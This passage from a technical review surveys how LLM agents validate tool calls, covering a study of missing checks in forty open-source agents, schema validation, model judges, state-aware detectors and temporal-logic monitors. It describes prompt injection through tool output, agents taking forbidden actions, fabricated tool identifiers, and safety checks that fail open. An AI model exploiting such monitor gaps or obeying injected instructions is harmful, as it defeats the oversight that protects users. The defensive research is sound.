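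The constraints applied after a reply arrives mostly serve to keep the program running. Of these, 557 extract the usable part of the reply, and 479 handle errors or retry. Only 114 test whether a value belongs to a permitted set or range, and only 59 constraints in the whole study request structured output from the model.

*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from scanning 692 open-source projects with a fixed set of rules. In 44% of them, the scan found code that treats free text from a model as if it had a guaranteed structure. In a hand-checked sample of 30 such alarms, 26 were correct. The scanner reads one file at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when a shared module in another file validates the reply. Weng and colleagues avoided some of these false alarms by following calls across files.

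In 18 of the 23 systems with enough constraints for a comparison, call sites where a reply decides something have no stronger protection than other call sites.

### Having a check and having an adequate one

Of the 2,699 constraints in the expected contracts, 63% are unmet: 39% are partial, 15% missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced. In most of these gaps, the programmer thought of the condition but wrote a check that covers only some of the values, circumstances or paths through the program, so a list of checks would not reveal the problem.

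The two contracts give opposite impressions of which phase is safest:

| Phase | Implemented constraints that the program enforces | Expected constraints that are unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 99% | 62% |
| In the prompt | 33% | 47% |
| After the reply | At least 97% | 72% |

Code tests almost every existing constraint on replies, but reply handling is the worst of the three when measured against what the task needs. The checks tend to establish only that a reply parses, while the contract also requires acceptable content. For example, the file that misled the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter parsed correctly. The prompt probably does better because the expected contract sometimes requires only that it state an instruction.

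Only 25% of the constraints that call for the highest level of assurance are capability-bound in the code. Programmers used a code check instead for 40% and a line in the prompt for 8%.

The contrast between 82% and 5.3% exaggerates the difference between having checks and having adequate ones. A call site counts towards the 82% if it has some check on each side of the call, but towards the 5.3% only if it meets every expected constraint, which gets harder as the number of constraints grows. The typical contract has four. If a program met each with a probability of 37%, independently of the rest, it would meet all four about 2% of the time. Even at 90% each, it would do so only 66% of the time. The median call site meets a third of the constraints in its contract. The 5.3% is largely a consequence of the 63%, which is the better measure of how much is missing.

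### Ten recurring gaps

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 gaps by cause and found that ten patterns cover 99% of them:

| Pattern | Gaps | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | 330 | 34 | Continue calls the model without checking the prompt |
| Over-broad authority | 90 | 27 | The planner in OpenManus can also delete plans |
| Underspecified prompt | 242 | 32 | CodeWhale does not tell its router that the user's request is data |
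| Faulty request assembly | 93 | 27 | PentAGI pastes raw tool output into a prompt |
| Partial format check | 249 | 32 | STORM can write an empty section into an article |
| Unchecked content | 253 | 34 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 30 | JARVIS makes no tool call unless the reply contains "yes" |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | 28 | Goose accepts the names of tools it did not offer |
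| Prompt-only check | 43 | 12 | Gemini CLI trusts the model's own "no change" flag |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | 28 | SWE-agent enforces one action per reply in only one of its parsers |

The first two patterns arise before the call, the next two in the request, and the next five after the reply. The last involves checks that apply on some paths through the program but not others, much as the Therac-25 skipped its turntable check on one pass in 256.

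Two of the patterns are most relevant to tool calls. One is the unvalidated action, in which the program runs the model's proposed action without checking that it was among the permitted choices. This can occur without an attacker. In one test of JARVIS, an assistant that selects tools from a catalogue, the list of candidate tools was empty, and in all five runs the model made up an identifier that happened to exist in the real catalogue.

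Fail-open handling means that the program responds to an invalid reply by taking a default or continuing as if nothing had happened. The default may be harmless, as in the JARVIS example in the table, where an unclear reply leads to no action. It is more serious in an optional safety feature of Gemini CLI, which asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code allows the call. Two later guards would have blocked the call on an error, but they receive an ordinary approval. Eiffel Software warns against exactly this practice of returning in a seemingly normal state after a failure. Fail-open handling accounts for 44% of the cases where a program permits what its contract forbids.

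### How many gaps do harm

The authors ruled out 83% of the gaps as security risks by hand, for example because the gap arose before there was any reply or because a later, independent check stopped the bad value. For 114 gaps (7%), they concluded that adding the missing constraint would by itself break or narrow a path from a bad value to a harmful effect. These gaps fall into 60 mechanisms, each of which a single fix could address. On a standard severity scale, 9 of the mechanisms are critical and 21 are high.

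The 7% figure covers only security risks, so it understates the share of gaps that make tool calls unreliable. The study excludes any gap whose only effect is a failed run or a lower-quality result. For example, if an agent draws the wrong lighthouse because nobody checked the reference image, the user loses time and money, but the study would not count the missing check.

Of the 60 mechanisms, 38 triggered at run time, and the authors reported all 38 privately to the maintainers with proposed repairs. Five of the 60 need only a model error, 38 need an attacker, and either can trigger the other 17. Nearly all the tests used a single substitute model, with up to ten attempts at finding an input that worked. They therefore show that a mechanism can trigger, but give little evidence of how often it would with the model a given agent normally uses. The model or its provider's safety layer refused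 in 15 of the 22 cases that did not trigger. That protection could disappear when a developer changes models, even if the agent's code stays the same.

The results are also limited by the choice of systems, since companies that keep their code private may write better or worse checks. The open-source projects differ in how often they call a model. JARVIS and STORM together supply 97 of the 496 call sites, while Codex supplies two. This does not seem to have distorted the main figure, which is that 63% of expected constraints are unmet across all call sites. The median system leaves 64% unmet, and the best leaves 33%.

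To test whether the missing constraints were the cause, the authors wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 mechanisms. Enforcing the constraint in code stopped the original attempt every time and a varied attempt in 35 cases. For three mechanisms, they also tried only labelling untrusted text in the prompt. This removed the effect in one and left another unchanged, while the third had shown no effect to begin with.

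They could run the projects' existing tests for 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all passed. This is weak evidence that the patches don't reject valid calls, since a project's tests may not include the unusual but valid calls that a new check would block. The patches closed 23 mechanisms completely. Some of the other 15 remain partly open because the constraint concerns what a reply means, which a fixed pattern cannot determine. Others remain partly open because they run the model's code inside the agent's own process, where no patch of this kind can provide a hard boundary.

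## Schemas, model judges and learned contracts: testing a call before it runs

The forty open-source agents usually tested whether a model's reply would parse, and much less often whether its content was acceptable. Developers who want to check more can add a ready-made test between the model's output and the tool. The simplest examines only the form of a call. Others ask a second model whether the values make sense, or keep a record of which tools the agent can use at the current step. These tests can check preconditions that no schema covers, but some also reject valid calls, and all let some invalid ones through.

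### What a schema can express

Tool calls are usually sent as JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A tool's input schema, written in JSON Schema, can declare the fields and their types and ranges. It can also forbid extra fields, or require a text value to come from a list or match a pattern. A program called a validator checks the call against these rules without using a model, and it always gives the same answer for the same call.

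Since July 2026, tool definitions may use the language's full current vocabulary, according to the list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026). Input schemas can therefore combine alternatives and contain conditions, as MCP Servers' *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* explains. This brings a few preconditions about meaning within reach. Suppose `generate_image` had a required `unit` field and drew pictures for printing at 300 pixels per inch. Its schema could give the width a different range for each unit:

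```json
{
  "if":   { "properties": { "unit": { "const": "mm" } } },
  "then": { "properties": { "width": { "minimum": 22,  "maximum": 173 } } },
  "else": { "properties": { "width": { "minimum": 256, "maximum": 2048 } } }
}
```

A call for a width of 300 millimetres now fails, whereas the original schema accepted the 300 as pixels. The model still has to label the number with the correct unit.

A schema cannot check a call against anything outside it, and its standard keywords cannot compare one field with another. The Model Context Protocol's proposal on validation errors gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose departure date must be in the future. The schema can require the date to match a pattern, but only the tool's own code can compare it with today's date.

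Checking only the form of a call can help a model choose a tool. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split a long list of tools into groups, had the model write a call for each group, and discarded calls with an unknown tool name, wrong field names or wrong types. The model then chose again among the remaining tools. With 20 tools to choose from, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on two benchmarks from 29% to 55%. With the benchmarks' original, shorter lists, the gain was under 5 percentage points. Part of the improvement comes from the grouping, which gives the model fewer tools to consider at once.

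### How constrained decoding can hide an error

At each step of writing a call, a model assigns a probability p to every token, a piece of text that is often a few characters long. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that cannot lead to a valid call and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)

Constrained decoding prevents errors of form, but it can also replace an invalid value with one that is valid but wrong. Suppose the user asks for a picture 128 pixels wide, and the minimum is 256. Without the constraint, the model writes 128, the validator rejects the call, and the model can report the minimum to the user. If the decoder enforces the range, the model cannot stop after writing 128 and has to add another digit, which gives a valid width between 1280 and 1289. The tool then draws a picture about ten times as wide as requested and reports no error.

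A required field causes the same trouble when the model has no value for it. If the user has uploaded nothing, a model that has begun a call must still put some string into `reference_image`. The developer can prevent this by allowing "none" as a value in the schema and catching it with ordinary code.

### Validation and error messages in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has required servers to validate all tool inputs since its first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Under the current specification, orchestrators should set time limits, log tool use and validate results before passing them to the model, but they are not required to test a call before sending it. If a server publishes an output schema, its results must match it. The specification does not define how far input validation must go. Its examples of invalid input are a date in the wrong format and a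 value out of range, which a schema can often catch.

The 2024 version of the specification listed "invalid arguments" among the protocol errors and "invalid input data" among the tool execution errors, so server developers could report the same mistake as either. The proposal that resolved this ambiguity describes how the code editor Cursor typically sent flight dates that fell in 2024 and, when given no explanation, repeated the failing call three times. The current specification's sample message gives the model both the violated condition and the current date, which it needs to correct the call: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025."

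In the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers of tool servers, a sample tool reads notes by identifier. When the model passes an identifier that does not exist, the tool returns an error listing the known identifiers, and the model retries with one of them. This works when only one choice makes sense. With reference images, if the model passes the identifier of a deleted photograph and receives those of two others, it may pick one of them, and the retry will draw the wrong picture without an error. A message that gives the cause and tells the model to ask the user is safer.

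A server can also request input from the user by returning a result marked `input_required` with a short form. The orchestrator then repeats the call with the answers attached. The image tool could use such a form to find out which photograph the user wants, since testing the call alone can't establish that.

### Asking a model whether the values make sense

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with an optional check by a model. The rules come from a description of the tool's interface in OpenAPI, a standard format that includes a schema. They test whether the tool exists, the call has the right fields, and the values fit their types and ranges. A helper model then compares the values with the plain-language descriptions. For example, a stock-price tool may require a ticker symbol such as AAPL, so it cannot use "Apple Inc." even though that is a valid string.

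The researchers tested this validator on single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. It accepted every correct call and caught every error of form. Of the errors in meaning, it caught 71% with GPT-4o as the helper, 69% with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The helper has instructions to treat an argument as valid when in doubt, which probably explains why the validator rejected no correct calls but missed some errors in meaning.

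Gecko then simulates the whole task. A model invents a plausible response to each valid call and updates a written summary of the situation. At the end, a model judge compares the summary with a checklist drawn from the user's request. If the plan fails, Gecko returns it to the planning model with the reasons, up to three times. Once a plan succeeds, it guides the real run. This raised GPT-4o's score on the leaderboard from 76.9% to 84.6% and the newer GPT-5.5's from 75.6% to 81.1%.

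The full system raised GPT-4o's score on the multi-turn tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%, but very little of that gain comes from validating arguments. The score fell only to 70.5% without argument validation, compared with 61.5% without the final judge. When given results from real tools, the judge still approved 12.5% of the failed solutions and rejected 3.3% of the successful ones. With invented results, it rejected 8.7% of the successful ones.

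The rehearsal also takes a lot of tokens, time and money. On the multi-turn tasks, it raised GPT-4o's token use from 30,200 to 108,700 per task. On simple tasks, allowing three retries instead of none raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds, the cost from 1.0 to 2.6 cents, and accuracy from 92.3% to 96.5%.

A simulated call cannot test whether an item exists, because the simulator must invent realistic data when a call looks up an item missing from the summary, instead of reporting that the item was not found. A lookup of a deleted reference image would therefore succeed. Zhang and colleagues suggest actually running read-only tools and simulating only those that change something. Gecko cannot simulate tools that return images or video, so only its argument validator applies to `generate_image`.

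### Values without a source and steps left out

SPARC, a component of IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, gives its model judges the conversation as well as the tool definitions. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC's three layers. Fixed rules check the form of the call. Model judges then look for an unsuitable tool, values that nothing in the conversation supports, and prerequisites the agent has skipped. The third layer converts units and formats, using code that a model writes for the purpose. If SPARC rejects a call, the agent receives the type of problem, the evidence and a suggested correction, and tries again.

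A judge's suggested correction can help, but if the suggestion is wrong, a caller that adopts it repeats the judge's mistake. Gecko's validator is allowed to name the invalid argument and give the reason, but its instructions forbid it to suggest a value.

Conversion can also require a fact nobody has supplied. If the user wants a print 300 millimetres wide, the width in pixels depends on the resolution. At 150 pixels per inch it is 1,772 pixels, and at 300 it is 3,543, which exceeds the tool's limit. A judge that picks the lower resolution produces a valid call, but the user should choose the resolution.

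The rule-based layer can run without a model, as Elhadad documents in *SPARC Static Validator Plugin*. This version can also repair types, for instance by turning the text "123" into a number. By default it only proposes repairs, and the documentation advises caution about applying them automatically because that changes the original request. If the toolkit is not installed, the plugin logs a warning and skips validation, so a developer who overlooks the warning will run calls unchecked without knowing it. This fail-open handling was common in the forty agents.

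The measured benefit of the full system is small. Wright and colleagues tested it on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers under a company's rules. With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, the success rate rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, or three more successes in 200 runs. The share of the 50 tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%, or two more tasks.

The component's documentation, Agent Lifecycle Toolkit's *SPARC*, also reports a direct test of the judges on 1,500 requests, each with one correct and one incorrect call. SPARC's true positive rate was 84.3% and its true negative rate 91.9%, at 2.5 seconds per call. The documentation does not state whether "positive" means a correct or an incorrect call, but the practical result is similar either way. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 calls are invalid:

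| If "positive" means | Invalid calls stopped, of 50 | Valid calls rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect call | 42 | 77 |
| A correct call | 46 | 149 |

In both cases, most of the rejected calls are valid. A judge that does well on a balanced benchmark can therefore raise mostly false alarms when it checks a model that rarely errs. Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine learned to ignore real alarms because false ones were so frequent.

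On multi-turn tasks, the documentation reports a precision of 94.4% (the share of flagged calls that belonged to the positive class), a recall of 90.5% (the share of that class that SPARC flagged) and an accuracy of 86.6%. These figures imply that about 90% of the calls were in the positive class. A program that put every call in that class would have been right about 90% of the time, more often than SPARC.

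### Inferring when a tool can run

*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) addresses preconditions that concern earlier steps. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires and produces, along with a label for its risk and, optionally, its cost. For example, `generate_image` might require an uploaded image and produce a picture. A filter tracks the facts established so far and shows the model only the tool that the task needs next.

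Writing such contracts by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work, so a model infers them from the tools' names, descriptions, schemas, documentation and execution traces, which record the state before and after a call. Ordinary code then translates the facts into a fixed vocabulary and rejects any that fall outside it.

Documentation was enough for preconditions but not for effects. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in only 84.1% of 283 steps and showed no tool in 7.8%. With traces, it showed the right tool in every step.

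That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the traces came mainly from correct runs of tasks in the same benchmark. Successful runs also cannot show which conditions were necessary. If every recorded picture was less than 1,500 pixels wide, there might be a limit at that width or no limit at all, and a failed call could show which.

In the final test, agents attempted 102 tasks with a registry of 100 tools. They succeeded in 77.5% of cases when they saw every tool, 99.0% with handwritten contracts and 98.0% with inferred ones. The inferred contracts also cut the average number of tokens per task from 26,172 to 2,528. But the tools were synthetic and returned prepared results, so nothing could fail or change unexpectedly. With only one tool visible, the model could hardly choose the wrong one, but it could still fill in the wrong arguments, which the filter does not check.

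### Rejecting calls to tools that are not on offer

Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, also start with the list of tools. They want to shorten the definitions that a model receives at every turn. Their program scores how close the user's request is in meaning to a brief summary of each tool. It removes tools with low scores and tools whose preconditions are false, then supplies full schemas for at most ten of the rest. A developer writes each precondition as a small function that checks, for example, whether the user has logged in or whether a search has already returned a result.

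The model still sees summaries of all the tools, so it may call one whose schema it has not received. A gate rejects such a call and returns an error with the names of the available tools. Unlike the permission filter that Uppala tested, this filter depends partly on a guess about which tools are relevant, so the gate can reject a call to the tool the user needs.

According to Sadani and Kumar, the gate fired on 2.3% of turns. In 78% of these cases, the model chose an available tool on the next turn, and in the other 22% it correctly asked the user for clarification. If turns were independent, about half of 30-turn conversations would contain at least one rejection.

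These figures deserve little weight. The paper projected the success rates from other publications. Its own evaluation consisted of constructing prompts and counting their tokens, without running a live model, so it could not have measured recovery. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting in one place that the gate never caused an unrecoverable failure and in another that the model failed to recover from three blocked calls.

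The token counts are better supported but puzzling. The paper reports a drop from 47,312 to 2,368 tokens per turn, yet it lists 4,820 tokens for the summaries alone. Adding these to the 2,368 would reduce the saving from 95% to about 85%.

### Seven faults in one image request

The published results do not allow a ranking, since each team measured something different:

| Test | Errors caught | False rejections | Delay and cost |
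|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko's rules | 100% of errors of form | None | No model needed |
| Gecko's helper model | 63–71% of errors in meaning | None | An extra model call per tool call |
| SPARC's judges | 84% or 92% | 8% or 16% | 2.5 seconds per call |
| Contract2Tool's filter | Wrong-tool calls fell from 1.46 to 0.02 per task | With documentation only, hid the right tool in 16% of steps | 90% fewer tokens |
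| Tool Attention's gate | Not measured | Not measured | 85–95% fewer tokens for tool definitions |

The image tool shows the differences in coverage more clearly. Judged by their designs, the tests would treat seven faulty calls as follows:

| Fault | Schema check | Gecko's validator | SPARC | Contract2Tool | Tool Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The width is the word "wide" | Stops | Stops | Stops | Passes | Passes |
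| The width is 300, but the user meant millimetres | Passes | May stop | May stop or convert | Passes | Passes |
| The model made up the image identifier | Passes | Probably passes | Should stop | Passes | Passes |
| The user has not uploaded an image yet | Passes | Probably passes | Should stop | Stops | Stops, if a developer wrote the condition |
| The model chose the wrong one of two uploads | Passes | Probably passes | May stop | Passes | Passes |
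| The store has deleted the image since the upload | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The width is 1,800, above an undeclared limit of 1,500 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Contract2Tool and Tool Attention limit which tools the model may use but don't check the arguments, so a developer would combine either with a schema check. Only a test that takes the user's request into account could catch the call with the wrong unit, the kind of error that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter.

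### Who writes the precondition

Every test misses the undeclared limit because each relies on what somebody has written or recorded. The tool's author writes the schema and the description, and the orchestrator's developer may add conditions in code. A model judge applies conditions that nobody has written down, but it derives them from the same description.

A model can also write out the conditions before anyone tests the call. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write a short program containing several tool calls. A model turns the task and the tools' documentation into a checklist covering whether the program uses the right tools, follows their documented signatures, takes its values from a real source and returns the right kind of output. The model then scores the program against the checklist and has it repaired, for up to five rounds, before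 the program runs once.

Across seven models, the checklist raised the average success rate on a benchmark of multi-step tasks from 62% to 86%. When the models instead ran their programs and fixed them based on the output or errors, the rate reached only 74%, because most faulty programs ran to the end without an error. The checklist was slower, taking 30 seconds per task with GPT-4.1 compared with about 3 seconds. It did not improve results on a benchmark of mostly single calls, where there are few connections between tools to get wrong.

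The method still helped when LeVine and colleagues shortened the documentation, but it did worse than the alternatives when the documented parameter names were wrong. False documentation makes the model "repair" correct calls, rather than just leaving it a gap to fill. Changing a tool's parameter without updating the description can therefore do more damage in a system with such a checker than in one without.

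### When the judge shares the caller's blind spots

A judge that runs on the same model as the caller may make the same mistakes. Gecko's simulator and final judge use the planner's model by default, and GPT-4o judged its own calls in the main test of SPARC. There is little evidence that using a different model helps. When LeVine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check programs by GPT-4.1, the success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 checked its own. They ran only three trials of the mixed pair, so the difference could easily be chance. SPARC's documentation recommends a stronger judge for a weak caller, but it gives no figures for the weak caller, GPT-4o Mini, judging itself.

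The form of the question seems to matter more than the choice of judge. When GPT-4.1 criticised its own programs freely, its success rate fell from 65% to 60%, while the itemised checklist raised it to 85%. Similarly, GPT-4o scored lower with all of Gecko's functions in a single prompt than with no check. A narrow question, such as which message in the conversation contains this identifier, requires the judge to find evidence. A judge asked only whether the call looks right is likely to pass any plausible call.

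Adding a second model or asking the judge a better question does not supply a fact missing from the judge's input. If that input shows that the user uploaded `img_7f3a` an hour ago, the judge will find the identifier well supported, even if the store has since deleted the picture. Ordinary code can query the store to check whether the picture still exists. *StateMirror* (2026) takes this approach for coding agents, comparing each call with the current workspace without using a model.

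## Preconditions that depend on current state and earlier steps

A well-formed, sensible call can still be invalid because of something outside it. A call to read `config.py` looks the same whether or not the file exists. An email to `kim.larsen` looks fine even if the user meant Kim Osei. A refund issued before its approval has the same fields as one issued afterwards. Checking these conditions requires access to the current files, what the user meant, or the session history, and a single component rarely has all three.

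### Calls that assume a missing file

*StateMirror* gives an exact definition for coding agents. Let s be the state of the workspace just before a call a runs, and φ(a) the set of conditions that the call assumes. The false ones form the set

H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : p is false in s}

and the call is a hallucinated tool call if this set is not empty. In Hoare's terms, φ(a) lists the parts of the precondition and H(a, s) the parts that fail. The cause of the mismatch makes no difference. A call that opens a file which a colleague deleted a second ago counts just as much as one that opens a file the model made up.

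The researchers examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source program that fixes bugs in Python projects, to find out how common such calls are. They used fixed rules to pick out calls that had ended in an error. People then compared each one with the workspace and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801, or about 8%.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
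| Runs with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Average number of such calls in those runs | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Hallucinated calls as a share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The two groups differ less in the last row, which is derived from the paper's counts, than in the second row. Failed runs averaged 30 calls, against 16 for the other group, so they had more opportunities for an error.

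In the 1,606 cases that the researchers could trace, agents that recovered needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens before the intended command worked. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never tried the command again, and those runs continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing.

In one study of hallucinated tool calls, 43% came from wrong paths, missing files and similar mistakes about the file system. Another 42% relied on Python modules, packages or names that did not exist. Only 13% broke a tool's declared schema, so a schema check would not have caught the other 87%. The true number of calls with false assumptions is probably higher, because the study started from visible errors. For example, an agent that opens an outdated copy of a file gets no error, so the study would have missed it.

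The StateMirror detector intercepts each call before it runs. Ordinary code first parses the command, its arguments and any Python script the command would start, and lists the conditions they depend on. Reading a file requires the file to exist, but creating one requires only its folder to exist. The line `from dvc import DVC` requires the package `dvc` to be available and to define the name `DVC`. The detector then checks each condition without changing anything. In this example, it warned the agent that the package existed but the name did not. If the code cannot work out a value, or a check is inconclusive, the detector lets the call through.

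The researchers tested the detector on 2,508 suspect calls from failed runs of four agents. Of the calls it flagged, 94% were hallucinated, and it caught 72% of all the hallucinated calls. For the best of three model judges, these figures were 69% and 53%. The detector took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, while the judges took 15 to 18 seconds. The judges had only a summary of the project, so the comparison mostly measures the value of looking at the actual files. Finding the precondition was much harder for the detector than testing it. Of its 390 misses, 288 arose while it was working out what a call would run and assume, and only 13 while it was checking whether those assumptions held.

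In live use on 385 tasks, the detector warned about 50 of 3,829 calls, and 46 of those failed as soon as they ran. When the researchers let it block calls in 79 affected tasks, the agent's running time fell by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the tasks either way. Blocking saved only the time and tokens the agent would have spent recovering from failed calls, because nearly all these calls would have failed visibly anyway.

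### The wrong Kim

A call with the wrong target often succeeds. Suppose a user writes "email Kim about the launch" in a company that employs both Kim Larsen and Kim Osei. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, study cases in which an agent chooses the right tool but applies it to the wrong person, document or record. They propose that a call may run only when every required target is bound to a concrete identifier. Each tool lists the types of target it needs. An email tool, for example, requires a person and may also take a thread and an attachment. If B is the set of identifiers the agent has chosen, the precondition is

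for every required target p, there is some b in B with type(b) = type(p)

This precondition stops a call whose recipient is only the name "Kim". But it checks only the recipient's type, and `kim.larsen` identifies a person, so the condition is true even if the user meant Kim Osei.

The proposal therefore includes a second test, in which the agent scores how well each candidate fits the request. The best candidate must score above a threshold τ and lead the runner-up by more than a margin δ. Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If both Kims score about 0.7, the agent has to ask which one the user meant. But the score is only an estimate of what the user meant, so the wrong candidate can pass. If the user meant Kim Osei but emailed Kim Larsen yesterday about something else, the agent might give Larsen 0.9 and Osei 0.5, and send the message to Larsen.

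The experiment covered 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Five models attempted each task with six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. Four of the methods had to act, while the other two could ask or hold back. Every run chose the right tool. The table shows one method that had to act and the two that did not:

| Method | Right target | Wrong target | No action |
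|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act only if confident | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Also require recorded evidence for the choice | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

The other three methods that had to act chose the wrong target in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. Giving the model a list of retrieved candidates did not change the rate. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. In calendar tasks that depended on timing, models acting directly always chose the wrong event, typically an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch itself. When people or objects shared a name, they chose the wrong one 20% of the time.

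The confidence test prevented 26 wrong actions per 100 runs, but it also held back at least 42 that would have been right. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they count a question as unnecessary only when the request had a single plausible target. Holding back that many correct actions may be worthwhile for deleting a customer's record but not for opening a document. The zero in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used prompts in place of the scores. The models judged their own uncertainty, and no independent test covered the cases they classed as certain.

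Ordinary code can make part of that decision by counting the matches in the company directory. If there is one Kim, the call can proceed, and if there are two, the orchestrator asks the user which one they mean. The question should include whatever distinguishes them, such as "Kim Larsen from the launch team or Kim Osei from customer support?" Once the user chooses, the orchestrator can fill in the identifier itself. Counting matches stops more calls than a well-calibrated score would, including some where the context makes the answer obvious.

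### Approval before the refund

Earlier steps are easier to test than intentions, because the orchestrator relays every call and can record it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a monitor that uses such a record. They constructed four sessions in which each call is legitimate and only the order or number of calls is wrong. In one, the agent issues a refund before checking the refund policy. All four sessions pass a test that checks each call separately.

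ContrAgent's rules are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. The sequence here, called a trace, is the list of an agent's actions in one session. It is finite because the session ends. Four operators extend ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next action | The next action is a log entry |
| F p | p holds now or at some later action | The customer gets a confirmation |
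| G p | p holds at every action from now on | No refund exceeds $42 |
| p U q | q happens eventually, and p holds until then | No refund until there is an approval |

A contract pairs an assumption A about the agent's environment with a guarantee G about the agent's behaviour. Both are formulas over facts that the monitor can test. A session satisfies the contract if "A implies G" is true of its trace, which resembles a Hoare triple applied to a whole session. For example, A might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and G that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If the policy service sends invalid data, the agent has not broken the contract, which helps trace the fault.

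The paper's refund example assumes nothing about the environment. Its guarantee is

(no refund U approval) and G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

A session could run as follows. The third row is the paper's own case, and the others follow from the formula:

| Proposed call | Approval already given? | Amount at most $42? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Approval | – | – | Runs |
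| Refund $50 | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Refund $42 | Yes | Yes | Runs |

When the monitor blocks a call, it removes the call from its record so the session can continue, and sends the agent instructions on what to do first. A rule that requires approval should test the approval tool's result, because a formula that tests only whether the tool ran is also true after a refusal.

Temporal logic can also express duties that arise after a call. The formula G(refund → F confirmation) requires every refund to be followed by a confirmation to the customer. No call can break this rule while the session is open, because the confirmation may still come. ContrAgent therefore treats the duty as pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and reports a failure if the confirmation never arrives.

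The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written procedures for banks, hotels, libraries and similar services. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety the share of forbidden ones it did not carry out:

| Safeguard, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
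| Model judge for each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the judge were safe partly because they also blocked legitimate requests. With a smaller model as the agent, the prompt's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's rules came from the same published procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so the test measures how well a program enforces existing written rules. The contracts did less well on 5,435 recorded sessions in which 23 models had done something forbidden, catching 75% of them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, not to misread events.

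The other three tests used recordings:

- On AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in tool results, the monitor would have cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all the models tested, most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call.
- On R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe sessions, 97% of its alarms were correct and it found 87% of the unsafe sessions.
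- On τ²-bench, which scores only the final outcome, it found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful sessions broke a rule against combining a message to the user with a tool call. That rule is minor, but other models took actions before required lookups and still passed.

For τ²-bench, the researchers wrote only the 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and order, and left out rules that need facts from the service's database. The formula in the refund example has the same limit, so a refund still satisfies it even if a manager has withdrawn the approval in another program.

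### A proof for every state the agent cannot rule out

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* deals with such hidden facts by making the agent prove that its call is valid. A program called the Airlock controls the tools and runs a call only if a proof checker accepts the proof. The Airlock works from a model of each tool, which formally describes every state that may occur during a call. If a tool has a precondition Pre(i, s), its model contains no states for a call that starts when the precondition is false.

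The agent has to prove that every state in the model respects the contract. If the precondition fails, the model contains no states, so that claim is automatically true and the invalid call would pass. The Airlock therefore also requires a proof that the model contains at least one state.

The agent sees only a part of the current state s, its view v. The proof must therefore work for every state that fits this view:

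for every active state s that respects the contract and has View(s) = v: Pre(i, s) holds, and the call with input i is safe from s

Suppose an agent wants to use `img_7f3a` but cannot see whether the image is still in the store. The image is missing in at least one state consistent with what the agent has seen, so the agent cannot prove that it exists and has to look it up first. StateMirror instead allows a call when the precondition can't be verified. That is reasonable for a command whose failure wastes a few steps, but not for a payment.

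The paper's main example of a restricted tool is settlement. In its travel contract, the Airlock holds 300 euros for a travel agency. The agency's agent can release the money only by proving that hotels are booked for all three nights and that the visa has been granted. With that proof, the release doesn't need the customer's approval, so the customer can't withhold the money.

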